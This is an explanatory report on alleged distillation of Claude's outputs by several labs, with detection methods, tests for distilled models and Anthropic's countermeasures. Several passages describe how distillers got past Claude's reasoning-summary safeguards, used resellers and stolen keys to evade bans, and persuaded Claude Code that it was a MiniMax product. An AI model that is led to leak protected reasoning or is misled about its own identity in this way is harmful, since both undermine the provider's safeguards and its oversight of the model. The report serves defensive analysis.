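Anthropic could not cheat by guessing, because it would soon pick phrases the researcher had never sent. A positive result would show, without relying on Anthropic's metadata, that requests to Kimi were reaching Claude. Sending the phrases directly to Moonshot would rule out a dishonest reseller as the cause. A negative result would mean less, because Moonshot might relay only selected customers' requests or might have stopped after Anthropic's report.

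If the relaying claim is true, it also complicates tests of the finished models. A researcher who finds that Kimi's online service writes like Claude may be reading Claude's own answers, which are no evidence of how Moonshot trained Kimi. Researchers can avoid this problem by running a downloaded copy of the model on their own computers.

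## Experiments on linking accounts and tracing trained models

Anthropic has not published its methods for connecting accounts, so outsiders can only check whether the task is feasible. In 2026, researchers linked accounts using only the timing of their requests, and traced trained models to their teacher models. They mostly used small models and simulated campaigns.

### Measuring whether accounts take turns

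When one program sends its work through many accounts, the accounts tend to take turns. Khilar measures this with the occupancy ratio,

R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is the number of requests that account i has in progress at a given moment, and N is the total for all the accounts. Var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

If two accounts each handle one request at a time and are busy half the time, each account's count is either 0 or 1 and has a variance of 0.25, so the two variances add up to 0.5. If the accounts belong to strangers, the total is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time. The variance of the total is also 0.5, so R = 1. If a single worker switches between the accounts without pausing, exactly one account is always busy, so the total stays at 1. Its variance is therefore 0, and R = 0.

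With more accounts, the result follows from the formula for the variance of a sum:

Var(N) = Σ Var(Xᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ),

where the last sum covers every pair of accounts. The covariance, Cov, is positive if two accounts tend to be busy at the same moments, negative if they take turns, and zero if they are independent. Independent accounts therefore have R = 1. If a fixed set of workers shares the accounts, a worker who is busy on one account can't be busy on another. This makes the covariances negative and pushes R below 1.

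How far R falls depends on how busy the workers are. Suppose K workers are each busy a fraction p of the time and send every request through one of M accounts, chosen at random. The total has a variance of Kp(1 − p). Each account's count has a variance of K(p/M)(1 − p/M), and the M variances add up to Kp(1 − p/M). Dividing the first by the second gives

R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M).

For eight workers who are busy 80% of the time and share 40 accounts, R is 0.2/0.98, or about 0.20, so the variance of the total is about a fifth of what it would be if the accounts were independent.

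R rises above 1 when accounts are busy at the same time, so a published value would have clarified what Anthropic meant by calling DeepSeek's traffic synchronised.

The same logs can show how many workers the operation is running. If a pool of accounts sends two requests a second, and each worker takes four seconds to get an answer and start the next request, eight workers must be running. In Khilar's tests, such estimates were usually within half a worker of the true number.

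### How well timing links accounts

Khilar's main live test served 742 accounts from two copies of a small open model. Simulated independent users held many of the accounts, and most of the rest belonged to pools, each run by a single operator. The test imitated a provider that has already caught part of a campaign, perhaps because some prompts revealed it. The provider knows 20% of a pool's accounts and ranks all the others by how well their activity fits around that of the known ones. For example, an account that is busy whenever the known accounts are idle ranks high.

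After 20 minutes, the ranking had an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 for four kinds of pool, which differed in how the operator's program chose the next account. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the pool ranks above a randomly chosen outsider. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A method with a high AUC can still make many mistakes. At an AUC of 0.97, an average of 3% of outsiders rank above each member of the pool. That is about 20 accounts if there are 700 outsiders, but 30,000 if there are a million. In an earlier run with 703 accounts, Khilar's method reached 0.97 for one pool. When Khilar took as many accounts from the top of the list as the pool contained, 72% of them were members.

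Other pools were harder to trace, with scores from 0.64 to 0.81 in the main live test. In an earlier run, the method did no better than guessing on a pool of simulated AI agents. That is a significant weakness here, because Anthropic reported that agentic work was among the main targets of both Moonshot and MiniMax.

Khilar also tried the method on three hours of logs from Chutes, a public service that runs AI models. Each hour had between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts but no known campaign, so Khilar added 11 simulated pools to the real traffic. Khilar developed the method on one hour and stopped changing the code before opening the other two. In every hour, the method ranked the same four kinds of pool at 0.94 to 1.00 and gave 10 of the 11 pools the expected label.

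The method raised no alarm for at least 96% of random groups of real accounts. A false alarm rate of up to 4% is acceptable for choosing what to investigate but much too high for automatic bans. A provider that checked 10,000 innocent groups could flag as many as 400 of them.

Searching without any known accounts worked less well. Khilar planted a pool that used its accounts in a fixed rotation, and the search of all accounts missed it in all three hours. The search did find a real group of 46 accounts that each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour. If a program had assigned those requests at random, most of the counts would have fallen between about 160 and 215, so something was spreading the requests evenly across the accounts. Khilar could not tell who ran the group or whether it was doing anything wrong.

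A provider can also test a suspected link with an experiment. For each request, it secretly chooses at random, with even odds, whether to delay the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. If the next request on a different account tends to arrive later after a delayed answer than after an undelayed one, one program is probably waiting for the first answer before it uses the second account. Chance is easy to rule out because only the provider knows which answers it delayed. The test linked the two halves of several pools, and in two runs it flagged none of 50 groups of simulated independent users at the 1% level.

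Khilar wrote down 68 predictions before running the experiments, and 52 held. One failed prediction concerned an alarm threshold that had worked in earlier tests but produced too many alarms on heavy real traffic. Recording predictions in advance makes it harder to report only flattering results, but it does not solve the problem that Khilar designed both the detector and the campaigns it was trying to detect.

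### A shared program is not proof of distillation

Timing can show that accounts share a program, but not what the program is for. Khilar included a legitimate company's accounts among the pools, and the ranking identified them perfectly (AUC 1.00), but it was less accurate for every simulated campaign.

If a provider has ten such companies for every distillation campaign and its detector flags both at the same rate, only one alarm in 11 will be correct. Khilar therefore recommends using timing to find the rest of a group that other evidence has made suspicious, and having a person review the result.

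Some innocent groups of accounts are easy to rule out because they are registered to the same company. Resellers and teams that share login details are harder to recognise. Anthropic said all three labs used resellers, so a timing test might have found all of a reseller's accounts without separating a lab's requests from those of other customers.

### What simulated sessions can show

Khilar placed simulated campaigns in real Chutes traffic. *Inference-Layer Security*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment in which both the attacks and the surrounding traffic were simulated. A program generates user sessions, 98% of them benign, and labels each one as benign or as one of eight kinds of attack, including distillation. The program links the features of a session, so a simulated bot farm has regular timing and shared devices, as a real one might. The paper then trains a detector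 to recover the labels.

The detector's score for naming the type of attack is its macro-F1. This is based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that the detector finds. For each type of session,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the average over all nine types, so a rare attack counts as much as benign use.

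Accuracy would be misleading here because a detector that labeled every session benign would be 98% accurate. Its F1 would be 0.99 for benign sessions but 0 for each of the eight attacks, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.11.

At first, the detector gave each session its most likely label and had a macro-F1 of 0.295. Most sessions are benign, so it tended to label doubtful ones benign. The author then added thresholds that let a strong enough sign of an attack override the benign label. This raised macro-F1 to 0.489 without reducing accuracy, but the detector still often named the wrong attack.

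It was much better at telling attacks from benign use. It scored 0.993 on a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.02. The score dropped to 0.313 when the author replaced the true labels with late, sometimes mistaken ones like those a real safety team would have. If a detector correctly flags 100 attacks but the team has confirmed only 30 of them, the other 70 will look like false alarms, and the detector's precision will appear to be 30% instead of 100%.

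This comparison requires simulated data, because nobody knows the correct label for every real session. The result is also a reason for caution about any error rate a provider publishes, including Anthropic's figure of less than 0.1% for its later classifiers. The rate depends on how the provider decided which accounts were legitimate. Providers have reasons to keep their labelled traffic private, since publishing it would show how many attacks got through and help attackers learn which signals the detectors use.

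Simulated data is limited because its author decides how attackers behave. A score of 0.993 shows that the detector learned the author's rules, which DeepSeek's engineers may not have followed. The detector also assesses one user's session at a time, whereas Anthropic based its case on comparing hundreds of accounts.

### Looking for the teacher in the student

A lab's finished model might show that it was trained on Claude's replies, which even perfect evidence about accounts would not show. This is possible because a student model picks up some of its teacher's traits along with its skills. For example, *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) describes a detector that correctly attributed two students to OpenAI's GPT. Both were trained on GPT's outputs but started from different base models.

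Researchers published at least four tests for distillation in 2026. Rawat, Chen and colleagues, in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, compare the sentence patterns in a model's answers with those of possible teacher models. Chen and Du, in *Poster*, train comparison models with and without the teacher's help. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, in *Watermark Basins*, look for a hidden statistical mark from the teacher's text.

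| Test | What the tester needs | Distilled models detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues | The suspect's word probabilities; an earlier version of it; possible teachers' answers, preferably with their reasoning | 13 of 19 made for the study; 6 of 7 public models | 0 of 19, or 5 of 19 with an unfamiliar teacher; 0 of 7 |
| Jang and colleagues | Text from the suspect and the possible teachers | 18 of 19 trained on maths; 15 of 19 trained on conversation | 0 of 19 in each group |
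| Chen and Du | Logs of the questions sent to the teacher; many specially trained comparison models; the suspect's text or word probabilities | All | About 2% |
| Chang and colleagues | A watermarked teacher and its secret key; text from the suspect | 79% or 45%, depending on the watermark | 0.1% |

The earlier version matters in Rawat and colleagues' test because some text is easy for any model to predict. They measure how much better the newer model has become at predicting each possible teacher's answers:

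score = (earlier version's loss) − (newer version's loss),

where the loss is the average penalty per token for failing to predict the text. Suppose that the loss on Claude's answers falls from 1.2 to 0.9, while the loss on Gemini's falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The newer model still predicts Gemini's answers more easily, but it has moved further towards Claude's, so Claude is the likelier teacher.

When the true teacher was on the list, this method identified it for all 19 students that the researchers had trained. Without the earlier version, the same measure never identified the right teacher for students of two of the three teachers. Deciding whether the list contains a teacher at all is harder, so the table shows only 13 of the 19 students as detected.

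This test would be hard for an outsider to use on a suspected student of Claude, because outsiders don't have Claude's full reasoning. When the researchers used only the final answers of the teacher DeepSeek-R1, they could not identify it as the teacher of any of the seven public models. Anthropic has Claude's full reasoning and could run the test itself, but a DeepSeek model trained on reconstructions of Claude's reasoning might still not match the original reasoning.

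An earlier version that had not learned from the suspected teacher may also be unavailable. Jang and colleagues tried Rawat and colleagues' method on 12 public models that various groups had developed from two students of DeepSeek-R1. When the earlier version was one of those students, which had already learned from R1, the method identified R1 for only three of the 12. If Moonshot had used Claude for several generations of Kimi, comparing two of them could fail to identify Claude for the same reason.

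Jang and colleagues' own method traced all 12 models to R1 from their text alone. It replaces each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and counts sequences of three to five of them, so the result depends more on how an answer is constructed than on its topic. It also measures how similar the possible teachers are to each other, so that a teacher with a common style doesn't appear to match every model.

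Their record of no false alarms in 19 attempts is limited evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. A test with a 15% false-alarm rate would still produce none in 19 attempts about one time in 20. The researchers also warn that the method has difficulty telling closely related teachers apart, and that failing to detect a teacher does not prove a model never used it.

Chen and Du's test relies on many small pieces of evidence. For each of 500 questions, they compare two probabilities:

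λ = log [P(result | distilled) / P(result | independent)].

Chen and Du estimate the probabilities from 50 comparison models that learned from the teacher's reasoning and 50 that learned from ordinary reference answers. One question provides little evidence, but 500 unrelated questions that each made distillation 1.02 times as likely would together make it about 20,000 times as likely. They add up the λ values and check whether the suspect's total is higher than those of the independent comparison models. With only 50 independent models, they cannot establish a false-alarm rate below about 2%.

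This test suits Anthropic unusually well because it needs a log of the questions that the suspect model's owner asked, which Anthropic has if it identified the right accounts. But Chen and Du used suspects with 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training 100 comparison models as large as a leading lab's would be extremely expensive. They also trained their comparison models with the same procedure as the suspects, and Anthropic doesn't know the labs' procedures.

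A watermark gives the most direct evidence. As the teacher model generates text, a secret key slightly influences the choice among plausible next words. Readers can't see the difference, but a student model trained on the text can inherit the pattern. Chang and colleagues at Meta test whether the suspect model's text matches the real key better than it matches unused decoy keys. If the text has no connection to the real key, that key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of outranking 999 decoys.

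The experiment covered 1,200 student models. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. However, the test cannot settle the February accusations, because Anthropic has watermarked only the text of Claude models released since August 2026. It may be useful for later accusations.

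### Tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax models

Of the four tests, only the one by Rawat and colleagues included one of the accused labs' own models as a possible student of Claude. They considered three Claude models among the possible teachers for DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top, which fits OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek better than Anthropic's.

The result provides little evidence about Claude, though. Two of the three Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, came out after R1, so DeepSeek could not have used them to train it. The researchers had to use a much older and smaller DeepSeek model as the earlier version, and they call this part of their work preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which has its own dispute with DeepSeek.

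Other researchers have measured how closely Chinese models resemble Claude, without testing directly for distillation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, gave 18 models customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They looked at choices the tasks left open. For example, every model must call the cancellation tool to cancel a flight, but only some look up the booking first to double-check it.

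They scored each model's use of tools for its similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Model | Developer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 83.0% |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | Moonshot | 82.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu | 80.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking) | DeepSeek | 77.6% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 76.1% |

The thinking version of Kimi-K2, which reasons before it answers, was almost as similar to Sonnet 4.5 as another Claude model was. It was also the closest of the non-Anthropic models in wording. Yang and colleagues then trained a student model themselves. Its tool use became more like its teacher's and less like an unrelated model's, so the measure responds to distillation.

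The gap between Kimi and the others is modest. GPT-4.1 scored only about three points lower than Kimi, and neither Anthropic nor the US agencies have suggested that OpenAI distilled Claude. The DeepSeek scores do not clear DeepSeek, because it had released every tested version before Sonnet 4.5 came out. Yang and colleagues also used the developers' own online services, so if Moonshot was already passing some requests to Claude, part of Kimi's score would come from Claude's answers. They did not test any MiniMax models.

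Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, did include MiniMax. They asked leading AI models to guess which lab's model had written a story, news article or opinion piece. The two most accurate models named the right lab for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of texts by models from eight other labs. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. They also attributed most texts by MiniMax M2.5 to Claude, and most by the newest MiniMax models to GPT.

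The guessers usually mistook Alibaba's Qwen models for GPT and Kimi for Claude, so they were probably responding to real differences in style, not just falling back on the famous labs they knew best when unsure. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason for these mistakes.

The findings on Kimi and M2.5 fit Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot and MiniMax, but a similar style doesn't show how a lab got its training text. A lab could have bought conversations with Claude from a reseller or collected them from public websites. Kimi K3 also came out after February, so its style is better evidence for the White House's accusation in July than for Anthropic's first one.

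Another reason for caution is that a detector limited to a fixed list of sources will pick one even when the real source isn't on the list. *Who's Behind the Text?* describes a detector trained on GPT, Claude and Gemini that had to assign every text to one of those three. When tested on text from five other developers' models, including xAI's Grok-4.7, it chose GPT most often for each of the five.

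### When a model calls itself Claude

People sometimes post screenshots of a Chinese model that says it is Claude. These are much weaker evidence of distillation than they look, because the web contains many conversations in which Claude gives its name. A developer that trains on web pages will pick up some of them, and its model may repeat the name even if the developer never sent Claude a request. The person who took the screenshot may also have told the model to call itself Claude, or may have reached the real Claude through a reseller that passed it off as the Chinese model.

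A model that doesn't call itself Claude may still have been trained on Claude's outputs. The US agencies reported that MiniMax had persuaded Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. A student model trained on those conversations would have learned from Claude to identify itself as a MiniMax product.

A model's phrasing is only slightly better evidence of which model it was trained on than the name it gives itself. Rawat and colleagues found the words "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to a set of maths problems, but many human teachers and textbooks use much the same sentence. Jang and colleagues' test is more reliable because it combines many grammatical patterns over hundreds of answers and checks them against several possible teacher models.

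### Could 150,000 exchanges matter?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges barely amounted to a substantial experiment, but Anthropic wrote that the labs' rapid progress depended in significant part on capabilities taken from American models.

Published experiments show that a model can improve with much less data than DeepSeek collected. Rawat and colleagues trained small models on about 1,000 answers from a stronger one. In the clearest case, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters raised its score on 500 maths problems from 39.8% to 53.4%. Khilar trained an even smaller model on 3,000 questions and answers and reported gains of 2.2 to 10.4 percentage points on school maths problems. DeepSeek's total was 150 times the size of the first dataset and 50 times the size of the second. Neither paper discusses whether DeepSeek's exchanges were enough to matter,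 but both give reason not to dismiss the campaign just because it was small.

The quality of the data made a large difference. When Rawat and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 1,000 answers from a Llama model without reasoning traces, its score rose only to about 43%. The answers that raised the score to 53.4% came from a different teacher and included its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the reasoning. Still, the results show that the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. Five of the 24 student models the researchers trained did not improve enough to stay in the study.

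These results can't simply be scaled up to DeepSeek. A small model that fails most of the problems has a lot to learn from a strong teacher, but DeepSeek's models were already among the best in the world and may have gained much less from the same number of examples. The experiments also tested only maths, while DeepSeek's requests covered many kinds of reasoning task as well as grading and politically sensitive questions.

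The value of 150,000 exchanges therefore depends on what DeepSeek wanted them for. If it used all of them to grade 16 attempts at each task, they would cover about 9,400 tasks once, which would be useful for an experiment but small for a full training run. Teaching a model to steer conversations away from censored topics is a much narrower job that might need only a few thousand good examples. On this evidence, Lambert is probably right that the exchanges could not explain DeepSeek's general ability, but they could have improved particular skills.

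Volume is less of an obstacle for Moonshot and MiniMax. Even if only a tenth of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were good enough to train on, it would have had 1.3 million examples. Having enough examples doesn't establish that Claude's replies made either lab's models much better, because both labs also had their own data and methods.

A positive result from one of the tests for distillation would not show how much Claude contributed to a model. Rawat and colleagues could identify a student's teacher after only 32 training examples, far too few to establish that the teacher had contributed much. The best measurement would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with Claude's replies and one without. Only the labs could do this with their own models, but Anthropic can approximate it with other models and has run an experiment on the value of reasoning traces.

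## Anthropic's countermeasures and their measured effects

In February 2026, Anthropic announced four measures against distillation: better detection, intelligence sharing, stricter checks on certain kinds of account, and safeguards that would make Claude's replies less useful for training. The measures did not prevent large-scale distillation. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, about nine times the total it had reported in February for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Better detection may explain part of the increase, since Anthropic can count only the campaigns it finds.

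Anthropic reported much better results on 12 October. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited "early evidence" that the amount of data distillers harvested had fallen by around 90 to 99%. The methods that produced this result mainly restrict access to Claude's reasoning, so they belong to the fourth measure, but they depend on the other three to find and remove the accounts involved.

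### Detection

In February, Anthropic described classifiers that looked for patterns of distillation in API traffic, including attempts to draw out reasoning for use as training data. By October, the company had a two-stage classifier on its main commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In a typical two-stage design, a fast program checks every request and a slower one rechecks the flagged ones. For example, if the first flags 2% of legitimate requests and the second clears 95% of those, only 0.1% of legitimate requests stay flagged.

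Anthropic put its classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. A low rate alone doesn't show that a classifier works, because one that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero. Most flags from even a good classifier with this rate can be wrong, because attacks are rare. The table shows a made-up case with a million requests, 100 of them attacks, and a classifier that catches 95 of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests.

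| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,095 | about 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flags that are right is

95 / 1,095 ≈ 8.7%.

If Anthropic banned the sender of every flagged request, more than nine in ten of the bans would be mistakes. Blocking only the flagged request does less harm, because a legitimate customer loses one answer and can try again. A ban can shut down a company's product, so it should be based on evidence from many requests.

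Pooling an account's flags makes a distiller much easier to identify. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a legitimate account with 700 requests, about the February average, would receive 0.7 false flags on average. If flags were independent, only about one in 240 million such accounts would receive ten or more. A distiller's account with just 20 attacks among its 700 requests would receive about 19 flags.

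In practice, false flags are correlated. A publisher that has Claude write worked solutions to 8,000 maths exercises sends much the same instructions each time, so if the classifier wrongly flags one request, it will probably repeat the mistake on thousands. Before banning an account, Anthropic would therefore also want a different kind of evidence, such as a payment card shared with banned accounts.

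Pooling evidence from a single account's requests also takes time that Anthropic may not have. According to Wallstreetcn, Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, an average account sent about 72 requests in two hours, which might be enough to judge it. The accounts that relayed requests for Moonshot sent about one every four hours. Anthropic could ban such a slow account within two hours only by linking it to accounts it already knew about, or by acting on a single request.

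The number of bans measures Anthropic's effort more than its success, since a reseller that replaces every banned account adds to the count without losing capacity. The speed of bans matters more, because an operator whose accounts last two hours instead of two days must replace them 24 times as often to keep the same number running.

### Sharing intelligence

Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. This can help because one reseller often sells several companies' models, so a server that Anthropic has linked to a reseller may also be sending requests to OpenAI.

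In September, Anthropic gave an example from its case against a network of fake dating apps whose operators had bought access to Claude through Chinese resellers. The operators used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models to suggest short replies and edit pictures. Anthropic sent the relevant details to those companies and told Apple and Google how the apps had passed app-store review. The case involved fraud rather than distillation, but a lab distilling several American models at once would also leave evidence spread across several companies.

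Companies have also begun to share their methods publicly. Anthropic published its October results partly to persuade other developers that defence is possible. On 20 November, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes its own defences and includes advice on how others could build on them.

The effect of sharing is the hardest of the four to measure. If OpenAI uses Anthropic's indicators to close a reseller's accounts, the success appears in OpenAI's records, not Anthropic's. Sharing can also spread mistakes. An innocent start-up that rents a server a reseller once used could lose access to several providers, each of which might take the others' decisions as confirmation of its own.

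### Checks on accounts and organisations

Anthropic said in February that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. It did not say what the new checks involved.

An identity check works mainly by making each new account more expensive. If a proxy network loses 3,000 accounts in 60 days and a false account costs $2 to open, replacing them all costs $6,000. If each account also requires $40 worth of forged documents, the total is $126,000. A large AI lab could still afford this, but a reseller that competes on price may have to pass the cost on to its customers or give up. The check does nothing against stolen API keys, because their real owners have already passed it.

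Anthropic can also act against a whole organisation, the unit under which a business customer groups its accounts. Banning a single account would leave a reseller with 30 accounts in one organisation free to use the other 29. In the dating-app case, Anthropic banned the operators' organisations, including many throwaway ones, along with accounts belonging to their employees. Mistakes are also more serious at this level, because 200 people could lose access over one colleague's unusual experiment.

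An even stricter control is to offer a model only to selected customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. As of September, it had seen no attempts to distil either model. That is encouraging, but a developer can't protect a mass-market product this way.

Stricter checks burden the people these programmes exist to help. A student at a small college or a security researcher without an employer may find it harder to prove who they are than a fraudster with convincing forged documents does. Anthropic seems to regard some of this burden as unavoidable. Distillation presents much the same problem as research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic concluded in September that classifiers can't reliably tell what a user doing such research intends, and that providers also need information about the account and the institution behind it.

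### Summaries in place of full reasoning

In February, Anthropic was still developing the fourth measure, a set of safeguards meant to make Claude's outputs less effective for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. The most important of these safeguards withhold Claude's full reasoning.

Customers who can see Claude's thinking normally see a summary of it. To find the cause of a wrong date on an invoice, for example, Claude might write 2,000 words of reasoning and test three explanations before finding the right one. The customer might read only that Claude checked the time zones and then found an error in the month. This is enough to follow the answer, but a student model trained on the summary gets little information about how Claude ruled out the wrong explanations.

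To measure the effect of summarizing Claude's reasoning, Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. It tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software that a model must solve by changing the code. According to Wallstreetcn, the student trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

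These scores correspond to 402 and 359 solved problems, a difference of 43. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 700. That calculation doesn't include random variation in training, where a second run with the same data can produce a somewhat better or worse model.

Summaries give less protection when the student model is weaker to begin with. For a student that would have scored 70% without Claude's help, full reasoning added 10.4 points and summaries added 1.8, so the summaries removed most of the benefit. For a student that would have scored 50%, the gains were 30.4 and 21.8 points, so a distiller limited to summaries would still have got over 70% of the benefit.

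OpenAI found a similar difference on coding and defensive security work. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on high-level summaries, both after ordinary training on examples and after a little reinforcement learning. The two companies that ran these experiments have the same commercial interest, but their results agree with the common-sense expectation that students learn more from more detailed reasoning.

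Neither experiment measures the value of the reconstructed reasoning in DeepSeek's earlier campaign, which is more detailed than a summary but is not the original reasoning. Summarizing Claude's reasoning also doesn't stop a lab from using Claude to grade its model's answers or invent new tasks.

### Preserved thinking

In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had both found a way around the summaries meant to protect Claude's full reasoning, and had recovered reasoning from Claude Opus. Anthropic responded with an API change it calls preserved thinking.

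A developer's software sends the conversation back with each request, including Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic encrypts this reasoning, so the developer can't read it, but Claude can still continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether anything before the encrypted reasoning (the developer's instructions, the available tools or the earlier messages) has changed since Claude produced that reasoning.

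If anything has changed, the API returns an error. Developers can instead have the API remove the affected reasoning, and Claude then answers without it. O'Shei reported that OpenAI adopted a similar rule, but that its API removes the reasoning automatically.

On several recent models, only the account that created the encrypted reasoning, or a linked account in the same organisation, can have Claude read it. A distiller whose account Anthropic has banned can therefore no longer continue from its saved reasoning on a new account. The rule should also lower the value of conversations that resellers save and sell, because the buyer gets the questions and answers but the reasoning stays encrypted. Older Claude models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones, which stops a distiller from taking it to a model with weaker safeguards.

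Anthropic introduced preserved thinking in stages. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation there, but a reseller could avoid the check by using accounts it had opened earlier or keys stolen from established companies. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check covers every API account, so distillers can use older accounts to avoid it only on the earlier models.

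### Charging for blocked requests

No filter stops every attempt, so the number of attempts matters. O'Shei reported that on OpenAI's internal test, attacks on protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At 0.2%, an attacker needs 500 attempts on average for one success, and a program can make that many in minutes if nobody limits it.

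Anthropic therefore sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. On 24 September, it also resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to Wallstreetcn.

If a request costs 5 cents and one in 500 succeeds, a distiller that pays only for successes gets each piece of reasoning for 5 cents. If it also pays for the 499 failures, each piece costs $25. For 100,000 pieces, the total rises from $5,000 to $2.5 million. Charging for failures does not deter anyone who pays with a stolen card. If the distiller uses a stolen API key, the key's owner receives the bill and has to persuade Anthropic to cancel it.

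For most legitimate customers, the charge for wrongly blocked requests is small. A company that sends a million requests at 5 cents each spends $50,000, and if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, the company pays $50 for answers it never received. But the classifier's mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across customers. Most companies may never trigger it, while a university group that studies how models reason might have a tenth of its requests blocked and still pay for them.

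### What the 90 to 99% covers

Anthropic described the improvement in several ways with slightly different meanings. The summary attached to its October post refers to a lower "rate of distillation", and the post itself refers to less harvested data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) has the most precise wording, quoting the company as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was 10 to 100 times lower than before.

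As worded, the figure measures how much reasoning distillers obtained, not how many of Claude's answers they collected. If a lab gave up on the reasoning and saved ordinary answers instead, that would count as a success for the safeguards, even though the lab could still train on those answers. The MiniMax campaign that Anthropic described in February targeted coding and tool use, where finished code and sequences of actions are valuable even without the reasoning behind them.

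The figure also depends on how well Anthropic can see the distillers. In this invented example, it detects most of the extraction before the change but misses some that the new safeguards do not affect:

| | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning taken by distillers Anthropic knows about | 80 | 4 | 95% |
| Reasoning taken by others | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| Total | 100 | 24 | 76% |

Anthropic would in good faith report a 95% reduction when the true figure was 76%. The gap would widen if some of the known distillers had switched to a new method that Anthropic didn't detect. But the safeguards probably affect unknown distillers too, because preserved thinking applies whether or not Anthropic suspects the account. The real gap may therefore be smaller than in this example.

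OpenAI's figures come from an internal test, so the company knows about every attack and can count every success, but its own staff chose the attacks. Anthropic studied real distillers, who adapt, and measured what they obtained, but it can count only what it detects. Each company's result would be more convincing if it also ran the other kind of test.

The range is wide, because a 90% reduction leaves distillers with ten times as much reasoning as a 99% reduction. If every one of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot between May and July had yielded a piece of reasoning, a 90% reduction would leave 2.3 million pieces and a 99% reduction would leave 230,000.

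Even the smaller number could be useful. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can get and partly on the computing power available to train it. The first thousand examples usually teach a model more than the last thousand of a million, so a distiller that loses 90% of the data loses much less than 90% of the benefit. Anthropic reported in September that, in its own research, distillation had produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the labs had harvested.

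The October results are still good evidence that the safeguards made extraction much harder. Distillers had been extracting Claude's reasoning on a large scale, so a quiet month would not explain a tenfold fall unless several major campaigns happened to end at once. It is less certain that the effect will last, because the labs had found ways around earlier safeguards within months and the October figures covered only a short period.

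### Costs to developers and to Anthropic

Preserved thinking causes the most trouble for developers of long-running agents. When a coding agent's conversation grows too long for the model to handle, its software may replace the older part with a summary. This is common practice, but it changes what comes before Claude's reasoning, so the API now rejects the request. Software that adds reminders to earlier messages or changes the available tools mid-task can have the same problem.

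Anthropic offers its own ways to summarise old messages and change tools without triggering the check. Developers who prefer to keep their existing software can let the API drop the reasoning, but Claude then has to work some things out again, which can use many more tokens. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap. Conversations that stay the same, however, are cheaper and faster to process because the API can reuse earlier work. A leaked transcript also no longer exposes private information in the reasoning. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps do not need to change anything.

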